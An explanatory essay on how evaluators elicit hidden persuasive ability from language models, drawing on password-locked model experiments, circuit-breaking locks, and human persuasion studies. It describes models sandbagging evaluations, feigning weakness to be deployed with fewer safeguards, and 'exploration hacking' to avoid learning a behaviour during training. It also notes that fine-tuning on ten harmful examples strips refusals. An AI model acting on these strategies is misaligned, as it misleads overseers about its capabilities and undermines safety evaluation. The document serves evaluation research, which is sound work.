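# Eliciting persuasive ability by fine-tuning when no gold-standard demonstrations exist

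## What does it mean to elicit a persuasive ability by fine-tuning?

Elicitation means getting an AI model to show an ability it already has. Large language models learn from huge quantities of text to produce more text, and what they produce depends heavily on how someone asks. Evaluators therefore try several approaches before they report what a model can do. They reword the instructions (the prompt), give the model tools, or fine-tune it, which means training the finished model a little further on data chosen for the task. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the purpose of elicitation as avoiding underestimates of what a model can do. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI institutes, includes elicitation experiments in its guidance to outside evaluators on running an evaluation.

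Persuasion is one of the abilities evaluators want to measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) defines it as an intentional effort to influence someone's opinions, beliefs or behaviour through communication. This definition covers both open argument from evidence and manipulation, which works covertly, for example by planting a false belief. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most capable models commit to assessing.

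Suppose an evaluator asks a model to convince a sceptical reader that the minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. The model describes what supporters and opponents believe, then invites the reader to weigh both views. This reply is unlikely to change anyone's mind. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports a similar case from a survey experiment with 6,157 participants. In one conversation, Anthropic's model Claude refused to argue its assigned side and discussed both sides instead. But the chatbots in the experiment almost always followed the researchers' instructions.

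An evaluator who gets a bland reply has to decide whether the model cannot persuade or merely did not. If the evaluator wrongly concludes that it cannot, the evaluation underestimates the model's ability because the method failed to bring it out. This is called under-elicitation. Someone with a better prompt, or the means to fine-tune, may later find the ability that the evaluator missed.

### Exhibiting an ability and possessing it

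*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines the difference between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability when it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt gets the model to exhibit it, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not in effect provide the capability. In the paper's example, translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary, because a model that knows no French could look the words up.

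Without that condition, the definition would exclude almost nothing, since most models can copy an answer from the prompt. For persuasion, an instruction to write as a veteran campaigner would meet the condition, but a prompt containing a finished speech that has already persuaded people would not. The definition does not settle whether a prompt that lists debating tactics or supplies prepared facts would meet it. Greenblatt and colleagues call their account informal and say they know of no rigorous one.

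Under this definition, one successful prompt is enough to show that a model has an ability, but no number of bland replies can show that it lacks one, because an untried prompt might work. Greenblatt and colleagues describe a capability as hidden from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt elicits it.

A model does not "possess" an ability in this sense if only fine-tuning would reveal it, as they acknowledge, although anyone able to fine-tune the model could exploit that ability. Allowing fine-tuning brings back the dictionary problem in another form, because enough training will teach a model things it could not do before. In the talk *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, Roger (2025), a co-author of the password-lock paper, distinguishes training that changes what a model is trying to do from training that teaches it something new. His example of the first kind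 is fine-tuning models that refuse harmful requests. Prompting rarely gets past the refusals, but fine-tuning on just ten harmful examples does. Ten examples can hardly have taught the model much, so it almost certainly had the knowledge already.

For persuasion, it is harder to distinguish eliciting a skill from teaching it, because a training set may contain thousands of conversations. This matters less if an evaluator wants to know how persuasive a determined group could make a model, since the evaluator may then teach it anything that group could. But an evaluator who wants to know how persuasive the model could be today, if it tried, has to worry that fine-tuning added the skill.

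### What counts as persuading well

The definition refers to high-quality responses, which in arithmetic means correct ones. An argument's persuasive quality can be observed only through its effect on the people who hear it, and researchers measure that effect by comparing groups.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation with a chatbot. A control group gave the same ratings without any persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the average rating afterwards in the group that the chatbot tried to persuade, minus the average in the control group. If the first group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, then

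persuasive effect = 61 − 52 = 9 percentage points.

The control group lets researchers subtract changes that the chatbot did not cause. Suppose both groups started at 51. The persuaded group rose by ten points, and the control group, which nobody tried to persuade, rose by one, perhaps because people answer a little differently the second time. The conversation then accounts for only nine of the ten points. The comparison is fair because random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start.

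The effect therefore has to be measured across groups. A single listener who moves from 40 to 55 might have moved anyway, and no one can tell how much effect a single reply had by reading it. The measured effect is also specific to the issues, participants and prompt used.

### Why a model may show less than it has

A model may give a bland reply simply because the prompt is poor, and prompts matter a good deal. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it to 10.60. Some instructions based on established ideas in psychology, such as moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values), did worse than the simple one. An evaluator who had tried only the simple instruction would have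 reported an effect about a fifth smaller than the same models achieved when told to concentrate on facts and evidence.

A prompt that brings out one model's persuasive ability can suppress another's. Chen and colleagues tried the winning information prompt on newer models. They measured the share of people who supported the chatbot's side afterwards, so their figures are not directly comparable with the points above. OpenAI's GPT-5 raised that share by 0.204, or about 20 people in every hundred, with a plain instruction, but by only 0.110 with the information prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the information prompt, raising the share by 0.203 compared with 0.174. The margins of error are wide, but GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was also less persuasive with the information prompt in their earlier experiment, so GPT-5's drop is probably more than chance.

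Training can also keep a model from showing its full persuasive ability. Developers train models to decline some requests and to stay even-handed on others, and the resulting low scores may look like a lack of ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran fifteen models through nine automated tests of persuasion, one of which asked for a paragraph in support of a false factual claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim instead of defending it. When it did argue as instructed, the listener accepted the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

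The listener was another language model, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person, and GPT-5.6-Sol may have defended mainly the claims that were easiest to defend. Still, the gap is large, and a second case in the same study points the same way. Anthropic's Claude-Fable-5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of rational persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that a persuasion score mixes ability with willingness. Willingness here can simply mean whether the model tries when asked.

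Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on an evaluation or task, can be harder to notice than an outright refusal, because the model can submit a weak argument that passes for its best. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models can selectively underperform on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their general performance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) concludes from this that rules based on evaluations may systematically underestimate what models can do.

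A developer might want to hide an ability from auditors, which Greenblatt and colleagues compare to Volkswagen hiding its cars' emissions. The model might also have its own reason to hide the ability. Roger worries that a system with its own goals could feign weakness so that its developers deploy it with too few safeguards. It is unclear how often this happens outside staged experiments, and in 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues knew of only a few natural elicitation failures of any kind.

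The evaluator cannot tell from the minimum-wage reply which of these explanations is right, but fine-tuning is attractive because it may help in every case. Roger's argument is roughly that a model can disregard a prompt because it has considerable control over its output, whereas training does not go through the model's reasoning in the same way. A mathematical procedure calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers to make a given answer more likely, then applies the adjustment. Roger allows that sufficiently capable models might find ways to interfere even with this. Greenblatt and colleagues tested the idea on models with deliberately locked skills.

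### What each training method needs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate examples. The evaluator collects prompts paired with example answers, called demonstrations, and training adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make similar answers more likely. The quality of the demonstrations matters a lot because a model trained on mediocre answers learns to give mediocre answers. The ideal is a gold-standard demonstration, which is at or near the best achievable on the task. Hackenburg and colleagues had none for political argument, so they trained on 9,270 conversations that had proved highly persuasive in their earlier experiments. This is a reasonable second best, though even the most persuasive conversations on record may fall well short of what a model could do.

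Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model using scores instead of example answers. In a simple version described by Roger, the evaluator first fine-tunes the model on a best guess at good behaviour, so that it at least attempts the task. The model then writes many answers, a scoring rule picks out the best, and training makes the model more likely to write similar answers. This cycle repeats. In principle, RL can train a model to produce better answers than its trainers could have written. It requires scores that distinguish good answers from bad ones, and the model must sometimes produce a good answer, because training cannot reinforce answers that never appear. Roger gives persuasion as an example of where this could fail, since a model might have a drastic new insight into how to persuade but never use it during training.

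A person doesn't have to provide the score each time. A reward model can learn from past human outcomes to predict how well a new output will do. Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations. It predicted from a partial conversation how persuasive the outcome would be.

They then used the reward model for best-of-k selection, which is simpler than RL. At each turn the persuading model wrote k candidate replies, 12 in one study and 20 in another, and the system sent the participant the one with the highest predicted effect. The persuading model's weights never change, so strictly speaking only the reward model is fine-tuned. The method can do no better than the best candidate, and it gains little if the candidates are much alike.

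All of these methods need good examples or good scores. Code can be scored by running it and a mathematical answer by checking it, but persuasion has no equivalent test. Dementaviciute and colleagues state that it has no gold standard, and the closest substitute, a measured change in real people's attitudes, is slow and expensive to collect. Evaluators therefore use a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the real target during training. Training will raise this score whether or not the model becomes more persuasive.

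A reward model trained on human attitude change stays closest to the target, but it requires experiments with people first, and its predictions may not hold for arguments unlike those it was trained on. Scores from other language models cost less. An AI judge rates how persuasive a text is without being trained on human outcomes. A simulated listener plays the person being persuaded, and the shift in its belief serves as the score. Neither method requires human participants, so the value of both depends on how closely they track real people. Records of human persuaders could supply demonstrations for SFT instead of scores. These records show real attempts on real audiences, but a model that already argues better than the people in them would be learning from weaker examples.

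## What do password-locked models show about unlocking hidden skills?

An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on mediocre examples and sees it improve still doesn't know how much ability remains hidden. For persuasion, nobody knows how well the model could do at its best. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding a skill themselves. They trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the skill without it. They knew what full recovery would be because they could test the models with the password.

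*Password-locked models*, an earlier post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out the idea. The aims were to test evaluations on models that "aren't trying" and to learn how well an organisation could hide what its models can do.

### How the lock works

Locking is supervised fine-tuning on answers from two sources, a strong policy and a weak policy. A policy here is just a model considered as a way of producing answers. If x is a prompt, y an answer and pwd the password, the training set is

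D_lock = {(x, y) : y from π_weak(x)} ∪ {(pwd + x + pwd, y) : y from π_strong(x)}

The first training set pairs ordinary prompts with the weak policy's answers. The second adds the password before and after each prompt and uses the strong policy's answers. A model trained on both sets keeps the strong policy's skill but shows it only when the prompt includes the password.

The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" 80% of the weak examples had a wrong password in the prompt, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would not treat just any odd sentence as the password.

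Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on one toy task and the four realistic tasks in the table. "7B" means a model has about seven billion weights, and Pythia is a family of weaker research models.

| Task | Model they locked | Source of weak answers | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
| MATH (12,500 mathematics problems) | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's solutions |
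| Code critiques (3,726 faulty programs) | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4's explanations of the faults |
| MMLU (15,439 multiple-choice questions) | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | The correct answers |

The Pythia models often made no real attempt at a task, so the researchers first trained them to imitate the strong policy. They justify this by noting that someone can usually write at least a poor example of what they want.

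Greenblatt and colleagues measured correctness, the share of problems that the model got right. Elicitation starts from the model's correctness without the password, and its correctness with the password is the ceiling. Prompting did little to close the gap. Few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt, brought no improvement. They also tried guessing the password and some simple jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), but only prompts containing something very close to the password helped. They had not trained the models to resist jailbreaks in general, so a more determined attempt might have succeeded.

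### Good demonstrations and mediocre ones

Fine-tuning was much more effective. On tasks that call for long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Fine-tuning on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full response and is easier to memorise.

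A single demonstration must have released a skill the model already had, as with the ten examples that undo a model's refusals. But the model trained on that demonstration between 256 and 1,024 times, and the researchers chose the number of repetitions that gave the best correctness on test problems. Even the one-demonstration result therefore relied on a dependable score. An evaluator who wanted to tune persuasion training this way would have to run an experiment on people for each setting.

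Fine-tuning on one subject also unlocked skills in others. The researchers fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as algebra, and tested them on the others. On MATH this worked as well as training on every domain, but on MMLU the results varied. They also locked one model on both code and mathematics. According to Roger, fine-tuning it on mathematics raised its mathematics score to about 30%, and fine-tuning it on code alone raised that score to about 28%.

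The effect persisted when each domain had its own password, although these locks were weaker to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that giving true answers in general is more salient to the model than giving true answers in a single domain such as biology.

Roger adds that this only helps if the model cannot predict which subjects the evaluator will train on. A model that predicted its evaluators would have good examples for code but none for mathematics could deliberately underperform on mathematics alone. These experiments are weak evidence that examples of persuasive charity appeals could unlock political argument in the same way, because every task had correct answers and the general habit of answering correctly may be what spread.

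The result most relevant to persuasion came from training on flawed demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama7B, which was often wrong. The locked models became better than Llama7B but often stayed far below their own best performance, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. The researchers think it may be too hard for a capable model to copy a weaker one exactly, mistakes included, so it ends up somewhat better than the weaker model. Later researchers have studied weak supervisors and audited sandbagging models more directly.

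An evaluator without the password would have seen only the improvement and could easily have mistaken it for success. In 2024 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that the Llama7B result weakens the conclusions anyone can draw from such a test. The same doubt applies to fine-tuning on records of human persuaders.

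A small improvement may not mean that the examples were good. As a check, the researchers fine-tuned locked models on more answers from the weak policy, which the models had already learned to imitate. Correctness still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but it suggests that almost any further training can slightly weaken the lock.

### Scores without demonstrations

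Greenblatt and colleagues then assumed that nobody could supply good demonstrations but someone could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Each answer earned a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if not. They started training with the locked model, which, without its password, answered about as badly as the weak policy.

One method was expert iteration, the simple version of RL that Roger describes. In each round, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems. The researchers kept the 64 highest-scoring answers, choosing at random among ties, and fine-tuned the model to imitate them. Over 50 rounds, the model wrote 32,000 answers, in effect producing its own demonstrations.

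The other main method was iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The model wrote two answers to each of 1,100 problems, and the researchers used only the pairs whose scores differed. They ran 12 rounds, collecting new pairs from the latest model each time.

Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and critiques if the weak policy was good enough. On MATH, the results were worse when the weak policy came from Pythia-1B, which rarely found a correct solution. Training failed when the researchers replaced the weak policy with one that picked words from a fixed random distribution. Roger says the results were still stronger than he and his co-authors had expected.

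When the researchers fine-tuned the locked model on a few mediocre answers from Pythia-7B before applying RL, it often reached high correctness in fewer steps. An evaluator of persuasion could likewise use whatever human examples exist just to get the model started. Greenblatt and colleagues advise stopping this first stage earlier than the model's correctness at that point would suggest.

The researchers also tried having GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, rate how correct each code solution looked, and used that rating as the reward instead of whether the solution was right. This sped up training at first but eventually made the code worse, because the highest-rated solutions were not always correct. The researchers could detect this by running the code. An evaluator using an AI judge of persuasion would see only the ratings, which would look fine even if the arguments had become less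 persuasive.

### Why RL needs an occasional success

Imagine that a locked model gives a good answer once in a hundred tries. The first 640 answers in expert iteration would contain about six good ones, training would make similar answers more common, and the next round would contain more. If the rate is one in a million, the chance that all 32,000 answers fail is

(1 − 0.000001)^32,000 ≈ 0.97.

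Expert iteration would then almost certainly spend 50 rounds training the model on randomly chosen failures. Iterated DPO would have nothing to train on, because both answers in every pair would have the same score.

Many current RL methods have the same difficulty. They generate a group of answers to one problem and compare each answer's reward with the group's average. The simplest version reinforces each answer in proportion to its reward minus that average. If every answer scores 0, every difference is 0 and the model's weights do not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run of this kind in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

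Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested whether cleverer methods could help when a model never earns a reward. They gave a small model a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten points each and asked it for the path from the centre to a named endpoint. The model never found a correct path, and four RL methods all failed to teach it, although three had features meant to help when rewards are scarce. On a much smaller network, where the model started with a success rate of about 20%, all four worked.

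Mixing in easier problems did help. When the training data included an equal share of networks with five branches of five points, the model learned to solve the hard ones too. Easy networks with only two branches were useless, because the model often learned to try two branches and give up.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports another remedy, for programming problems on which no attempt passed every test. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps before climbing.

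Persuasion has one advantage over these examples, which is that attitude change comes in degrees, so a group of replies will rarely all score zero. But if the replies are much alike, the differences in their persuasiveness may be smaller than the random variation between listeners, and training will then mostly reinforce replies that scored well by chance. A graded score also only helps the model improve on approaches it already tries. Roger gives the example of a secret password that AI systems might use to start an uprising. Evaluators could recognise it by its effect if anyone typed it, but random attempts would almost never produce it.

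A model could also exploit this deliberately by almost never producing a behaviour that it expects humans never to demonstrate. Roger and Greenblatt call this strategy exploration hacking in a post about the experiments.

### Code critiques, the task nearest to persuasion

Code critiques are the task in these experiments most like persuasion, because the model writes open-ended prose and many wordings can be good. GPT-4 took correct programs it had written, added a mistake to each and explained the mistake. The locked model then had to write its own explanation.

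Nobody can check such an explanation by running it, so Greenblatt and colleagues compared each critique with GPT-4's explanation using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a critique as valid if its similarity to GPT-4's explanation (the cosine of the angle between the two lists) was high enough, and chose a cut-off of 0.8 after labelling 50 critiques by hand. They call the measure imperfect but say it was about as informative as asking GPT-4 for a rating, and much cheaper.

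This was the only task on which good demonstrations did not bring the model near its ceiling. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's explanations improved performance after only a few examples, but progress then stalled. This is surprising because the model's answers are scored against those same explanations, so each explanation would itself score a perfect 1.

The researchers give two related reasons: the locked model probably could not imitate GPT-4's explanations well, and the strong policy that set the ceiling had gone through iterated DPO after supervised fine-tuning, which made it better than imitation alone could. When they fine-tuned the locked model on the strong policy's critiques, it came very close to the ceiling.

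An excellent demonstration can therefore still be poor training data for a particular model. The most effective demonstrations came from a version of the same model that showed the skill, but an evaluator looking for a hidden skill has no such version. A speech by a gifted human campaigner may, like GPT-4's explanations, be impressive but hard for the model to reproduce.

I would be cautious about the size of the gap, though.

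The iterated DPO that produced the strong policy used embedding similarity as its reward, and the same measure later served as the test. Part of the ceiling may therefore reflect skill at matching GPT-4's wording rather than skill at finding mistakes, and the experiment cannot separate the two. The same doubt applies to the success of RL on this task. Persuasion lacks even this imperfect measure, since there is no reference speech to compare a new one with.

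### How a planted lock differs from a natural one

Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways their models may differ from models with naturally hidden abilities. A password-locked model can follow a simple rule about whether the password is present, whereas a natural failure may depend on context in much more complicated ways. The weak policy had also learned from the strong one, so RL had some good answers to build on. A model with a naturally hidden ability might never produce any. Finally, the researchers had trained most of their strong policies specifically for the task, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to elicit.

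An experiment with a toy task tested a related worry, that fine-tuning adds only a thin layer of bad behaviour that more fine-tuning easily removes. Small models learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Some learned the task normally and were password-locked afterwards, while others were trained with the lock from the start. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as many demonstrations, but still only a small number.

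Roger and Greenblatt point out that the locked models had seen good answers during training, whereas a model hiding a new skill would have to work out good answers by reasoning. The toy task does not address this difference. Roger suggests a test closer to the second case. A model that is good at mathematics and good at Welsh is probably good at mathematics in Welsh without having practised it, so researchers could train it to do badly at mathematics in Welsh and then try to recover the skill. As of January 2025, he and his colleagues had not run this experiment.

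The two also warn that their RL results may be considerably too optimistic about a model that is trying to hide something, because such a model might influence what it learns from each round of training. They still take the experiments as evidence that models will struggle to sandbag on checkable tasks, which is less reassuring for persuasion than for code because persuasion is harder to check.

The results are also less informative about a model that gives bland replies because nobody has found the right prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues say that such a model may need many more demonstrations than theirs did, since good answers may be less salient to it. Fine-tuning on one good speech may therefore not be enough to elicit persuasive ability.

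### Later tests with harder locks

Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared several elicitation methods on locked models and added a tougher lock. It combines a password with circuit-breaking, training that disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, summarise the results as showing that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden skills, but only fine-tuning could do so on code generation. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

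Le and colleagues then tested fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models, the largest with 32 billion weights. They measured recovery as

(accuracy after elicitation − locked accuracy) / (accuracy with password − locked accuracy).

On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the gap, which extends the 2024 result to larger models. Adding circuit-breaking to a password lock, however, limited recovery to at most 19%. The model still had the skill, because it remained accurate when given the password.

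Le and colleagues' own method, reference-grafting, edits the model's internal activity while it runs instead of changing its weights. It did as well as fine-tuning on the plain locks. On the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when judged only by which answer the model favoured. But the text the model wrote was largely incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when Le and colleagues required coherent answers. The same problem could affect tests of open-ended writing such as persuasion, where a skill is useful only if the model can use it in whole paragraphs.

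*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite results on models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. On a password-locked version of Mistral's base model, full fine-tuning reached an average accuracy of 28%, while putting five worked examples in the prompt reached 58%. On the circuit-broken version, fine-tuning reached 58% and the five examples 27%.

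The training data may explain part of the conflict. Niyigaba and colleagues drew their demonstrations from a pool of 400 general-knowledge questions, whereas the released models use questions about hazardous knowledge, according to Le and colleagues. Le and colleagues also built their own locks for their main fine-tuning comparison. No one has shown that either difference caused the conflict.

Fine-tuning results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across five runs on the password-locked base model. An evaluator who trained the model only once could have badly misjudged its ability. Repeating the training and also trying worked examples in the prompt would have caught the error. These checks take little effort with multiple-choice questions, but for persuasion each extra run needs its own group of listeners.

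## Why are verified examples of good persuasion so hard to get?

Anyone can rerun a test on a piece of code and get the same result, and can run the same tests on a rival program. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes such scores as verifiable rewards, meaning a computer can check them automatically. An evaluator testing a speech in favour of a higher minimum wage has to try it on someone, and the result depends on who the listener is.

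### No answer key

A listener can hear the case for a policy for the first time only once. If one argument moves someone's support from 40 to 55, the evaluator cannot return them to 40 and try another. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* and let participants come back for several sessions. Within each study, every session covered a different issue, and the analysis accounted for how many conversations a person had already had.

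People differ in how much they change their views, so trying the second argument on somebody else is a different test. In the 2025 political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants but 15.2 among those who had disagreed at the start. People who already agree have less room to move up the scale, which may explain part of the gap.

The survey scale can also create apparent differences between groups. A simulation in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (2024) gives American Democrats and Republicans the same underlying change in attitude to greenhouse gas regulation. If the survey records only support or opposition, the parties still seem to respond differently, because one has more people near the dividing line. Chen and colleagues mainly counted supporters, so their main measure showed no change for someone who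 moved from strong opposition to indifference. They also report results on the full scale. Whether an argument is recorded as persuasive therefore depends partly on who heard it and how the survey counted their answers.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as persuasion. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models with people. Some measured support for a policy, one measured how often people complied, and one asked how effective a message seemed, which may overstate its real effect. About 76% of the variation in the results could not be explained by chance. An evaluator who pooled the winning messages from such studies would be combining messages that won on different measures.

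Persuasion also has no equivalent of the password that reveals a locked model's full ability, so its ceiling is unknown. Some theories of communication hold that there are hard psychological limits on how far people can be persuaded. The closest Hackenburg and colleagues came to finding the limit in 2025 was an average effect of 15.9 points, in the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive. This was only the best of what they had tried, and they leave the upper limit to future work. Without a known upper limit, nobody can certify a demonstration as gold-standard.

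### What one conversation can show

An evaluator might settle for good examples and keep the conversations after which listeners moved furthest. The trouble is that a single listener's change in rating mixes several things:

change = average effect + quality of this conversation + this listener's reaction + survey noise

Quality here means how much more persuasive than average the conversation would be if many similar people had it. The listener's reaction covers everything particular to the person, such as stubbornness or having a relative who earns the minimum wage. Survey noise is variation in answers that doesn't reflect a change of mind, such as marking 62 one time and 57 another. Researchers can reduce this noise by averaging answers to several questions, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with three.

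The evaluator sees only the total. Suppose that quality varies between conversations with a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of 2 points, and that listeners' reactions and survey noise together have a standard deviation of 18. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of unrelated quantities add up. The share of the variance that comes from quality is then

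2² / (2² + 18²) = 4 / 328 ≈ 1.2%.

On these figures, a conversation that scored 20 points above average would typically be only about a quarter of a point better than average. The rest of its lead would come from a receptive listener or from noise.

The 2 points are a guess, but evidence on human persuaders suggests that the real differences between them may be small. In their comparison of AI with people, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the average effects of persuaders in the same class had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Among elite debaters, they found no more variation than chance would produce. With differences that small and the same 18 points of noise, each persuader would need about 660 conversations before half the variation in average scores reflected skill. The debaters had about 18 conversations each. One person's conversations may well vary more in quality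 than these averages do, but one rating per conversation isn't enough to measure that variation.

For a fixed text, averaging ratings from many readers removes much of this noise. If 81 people rate the same message, the noise falls from 18 points for a single rating to 18/√81 = 2 points for the average, which is as large as the assumed differences in quality. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) applies the same principle to written political messages, estimating each message's effect on a group of readers and then separating sampling error from real variation between messages, models and issues.

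A conversation cannot be repeated in this way because the model's replies depend on what the listener writes. Averaging many conversations measures how persuasive the model is but doesn't identify which conversations were good. Switching to fixed messages would leave out part of the ability being tested. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the figure was 52%.

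### How many people a comparison takes

Noise also makes it expensive to tell whether one model is more persuasive than another, which an evaluator must do to find out whether fine-tuning helped. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d² ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d².

Here d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect, and σ is the residual standard deviation, the spread in final ratings within a group after adjusting for people's initial ratings. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally persuasive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both groups' averages.

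If σ is 18, detecting a 1-point difference takes 15.7 × 18², or about 5,100 people per group. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 200 per group, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference.

The σ of 18 is an assumption, but published data allow a rough check. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 1,396 conversations with an AI slowed to human speed against 1,081 with coached debaters. Their 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to +1.6 points, which implies a σ of about 21. This estimate is approximate because their analysis also accounts for people who appear more than once, but it suggests that 18 may be a little low.

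| Difference to detect | People per group if σ = 18 | People per group if σ = 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,100 | 6,900 |
| 2 points | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| 5 points | 200 | 280 |

Similarly persuasive models are hard to rank even in very large studies. Chen and colleagues' first experiment had 12,988 participants, yet each model's effect on each issue still had a standard error of 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 beat xAI's Grok 4 on immigration by 19.0 points to 18.8, but Grok 4 led on the minimum wage by 12.7 to 11.7. Neither gap is large enough to show which model is more persuasive. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both issues, which is better evidence of a real lead.

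Testing several training settings multiplies the number of listeners needed. Ten versions with 5,100 listeners each would require 51,000 people, and correcting for the extra false positives that come from making many comparisons would require more.

### Training with live listeners

Reinforcement learning would need people throughout training as well as at the end. The expert-iteration runs on password-locked models scored 32,000 answers. If each score required a conversation of nine minutes, the average in the 2025 political experiments, one run would take

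32,000 × 9 minutes = 288,000 minutes = 4,800 participant-hours.

At about £12 an hour, the rate Hackenburg and colleagues paid the people being persuaded, this comes to £57,600 in wages. A government institute or a large AI company could afford that, but it would get only one noisy score per conversation.

Expert iteration trains only on the top-scoring tenth of each batch. Suppose again that quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, that everything else affecting the rating has a standard deviation of 18, and that both follow a bell curve. If scores measured quality perfectly, the top tenth would be about 3.5 points more persuasive than average. If the trainer selects on one listener's change in rating, the advantage is only about 0.4 points, so the model would mostly imitate conversations no better than the ones it already produced.

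RL is still possible with this kind of noise because random errors push the model in different directions and tend to cancel over many conversations. But the trainer must either collect more conversations before each update or make smaller updates, and both make the run longer.

Other errors do not cancel out. Keeping the conversations with the largest rating changes favours people who disagreed at the start, because they tend to move further whatever the model writes. The trainer can reduce this bias by subtracting the change expected from someone with the same starting rating. Listeners also give their final rating only at the end of a conversation, which averaged seven turns in the 2025 experiments, so a weak reply in a successful conversation gets the same credit as the reply that changed the listener's mind.

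Delay is also a problem because RL works best on answers from the latest version of the model. A round of 640 conversations takes 96 participant-hours. In their comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues opened their platform for four hours a day, and a round would fit into one such session if 24 conversations ran at once. Fifty rounds would then take 50 days. If the trainer scored each conversation by the listener's attitude a month later, and waited for the scores before starting the next round, the run would take more than four years. Continuing without waiting would save time, but the scores would be for an older version's answers, and would be less useful the more the model had changed.

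### Petitions, donations and clicks

A trainer could score what people do instead of what they say they believe. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models could persuade British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant giving a name and email address. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. It also led participants to give an extra 4.9% of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

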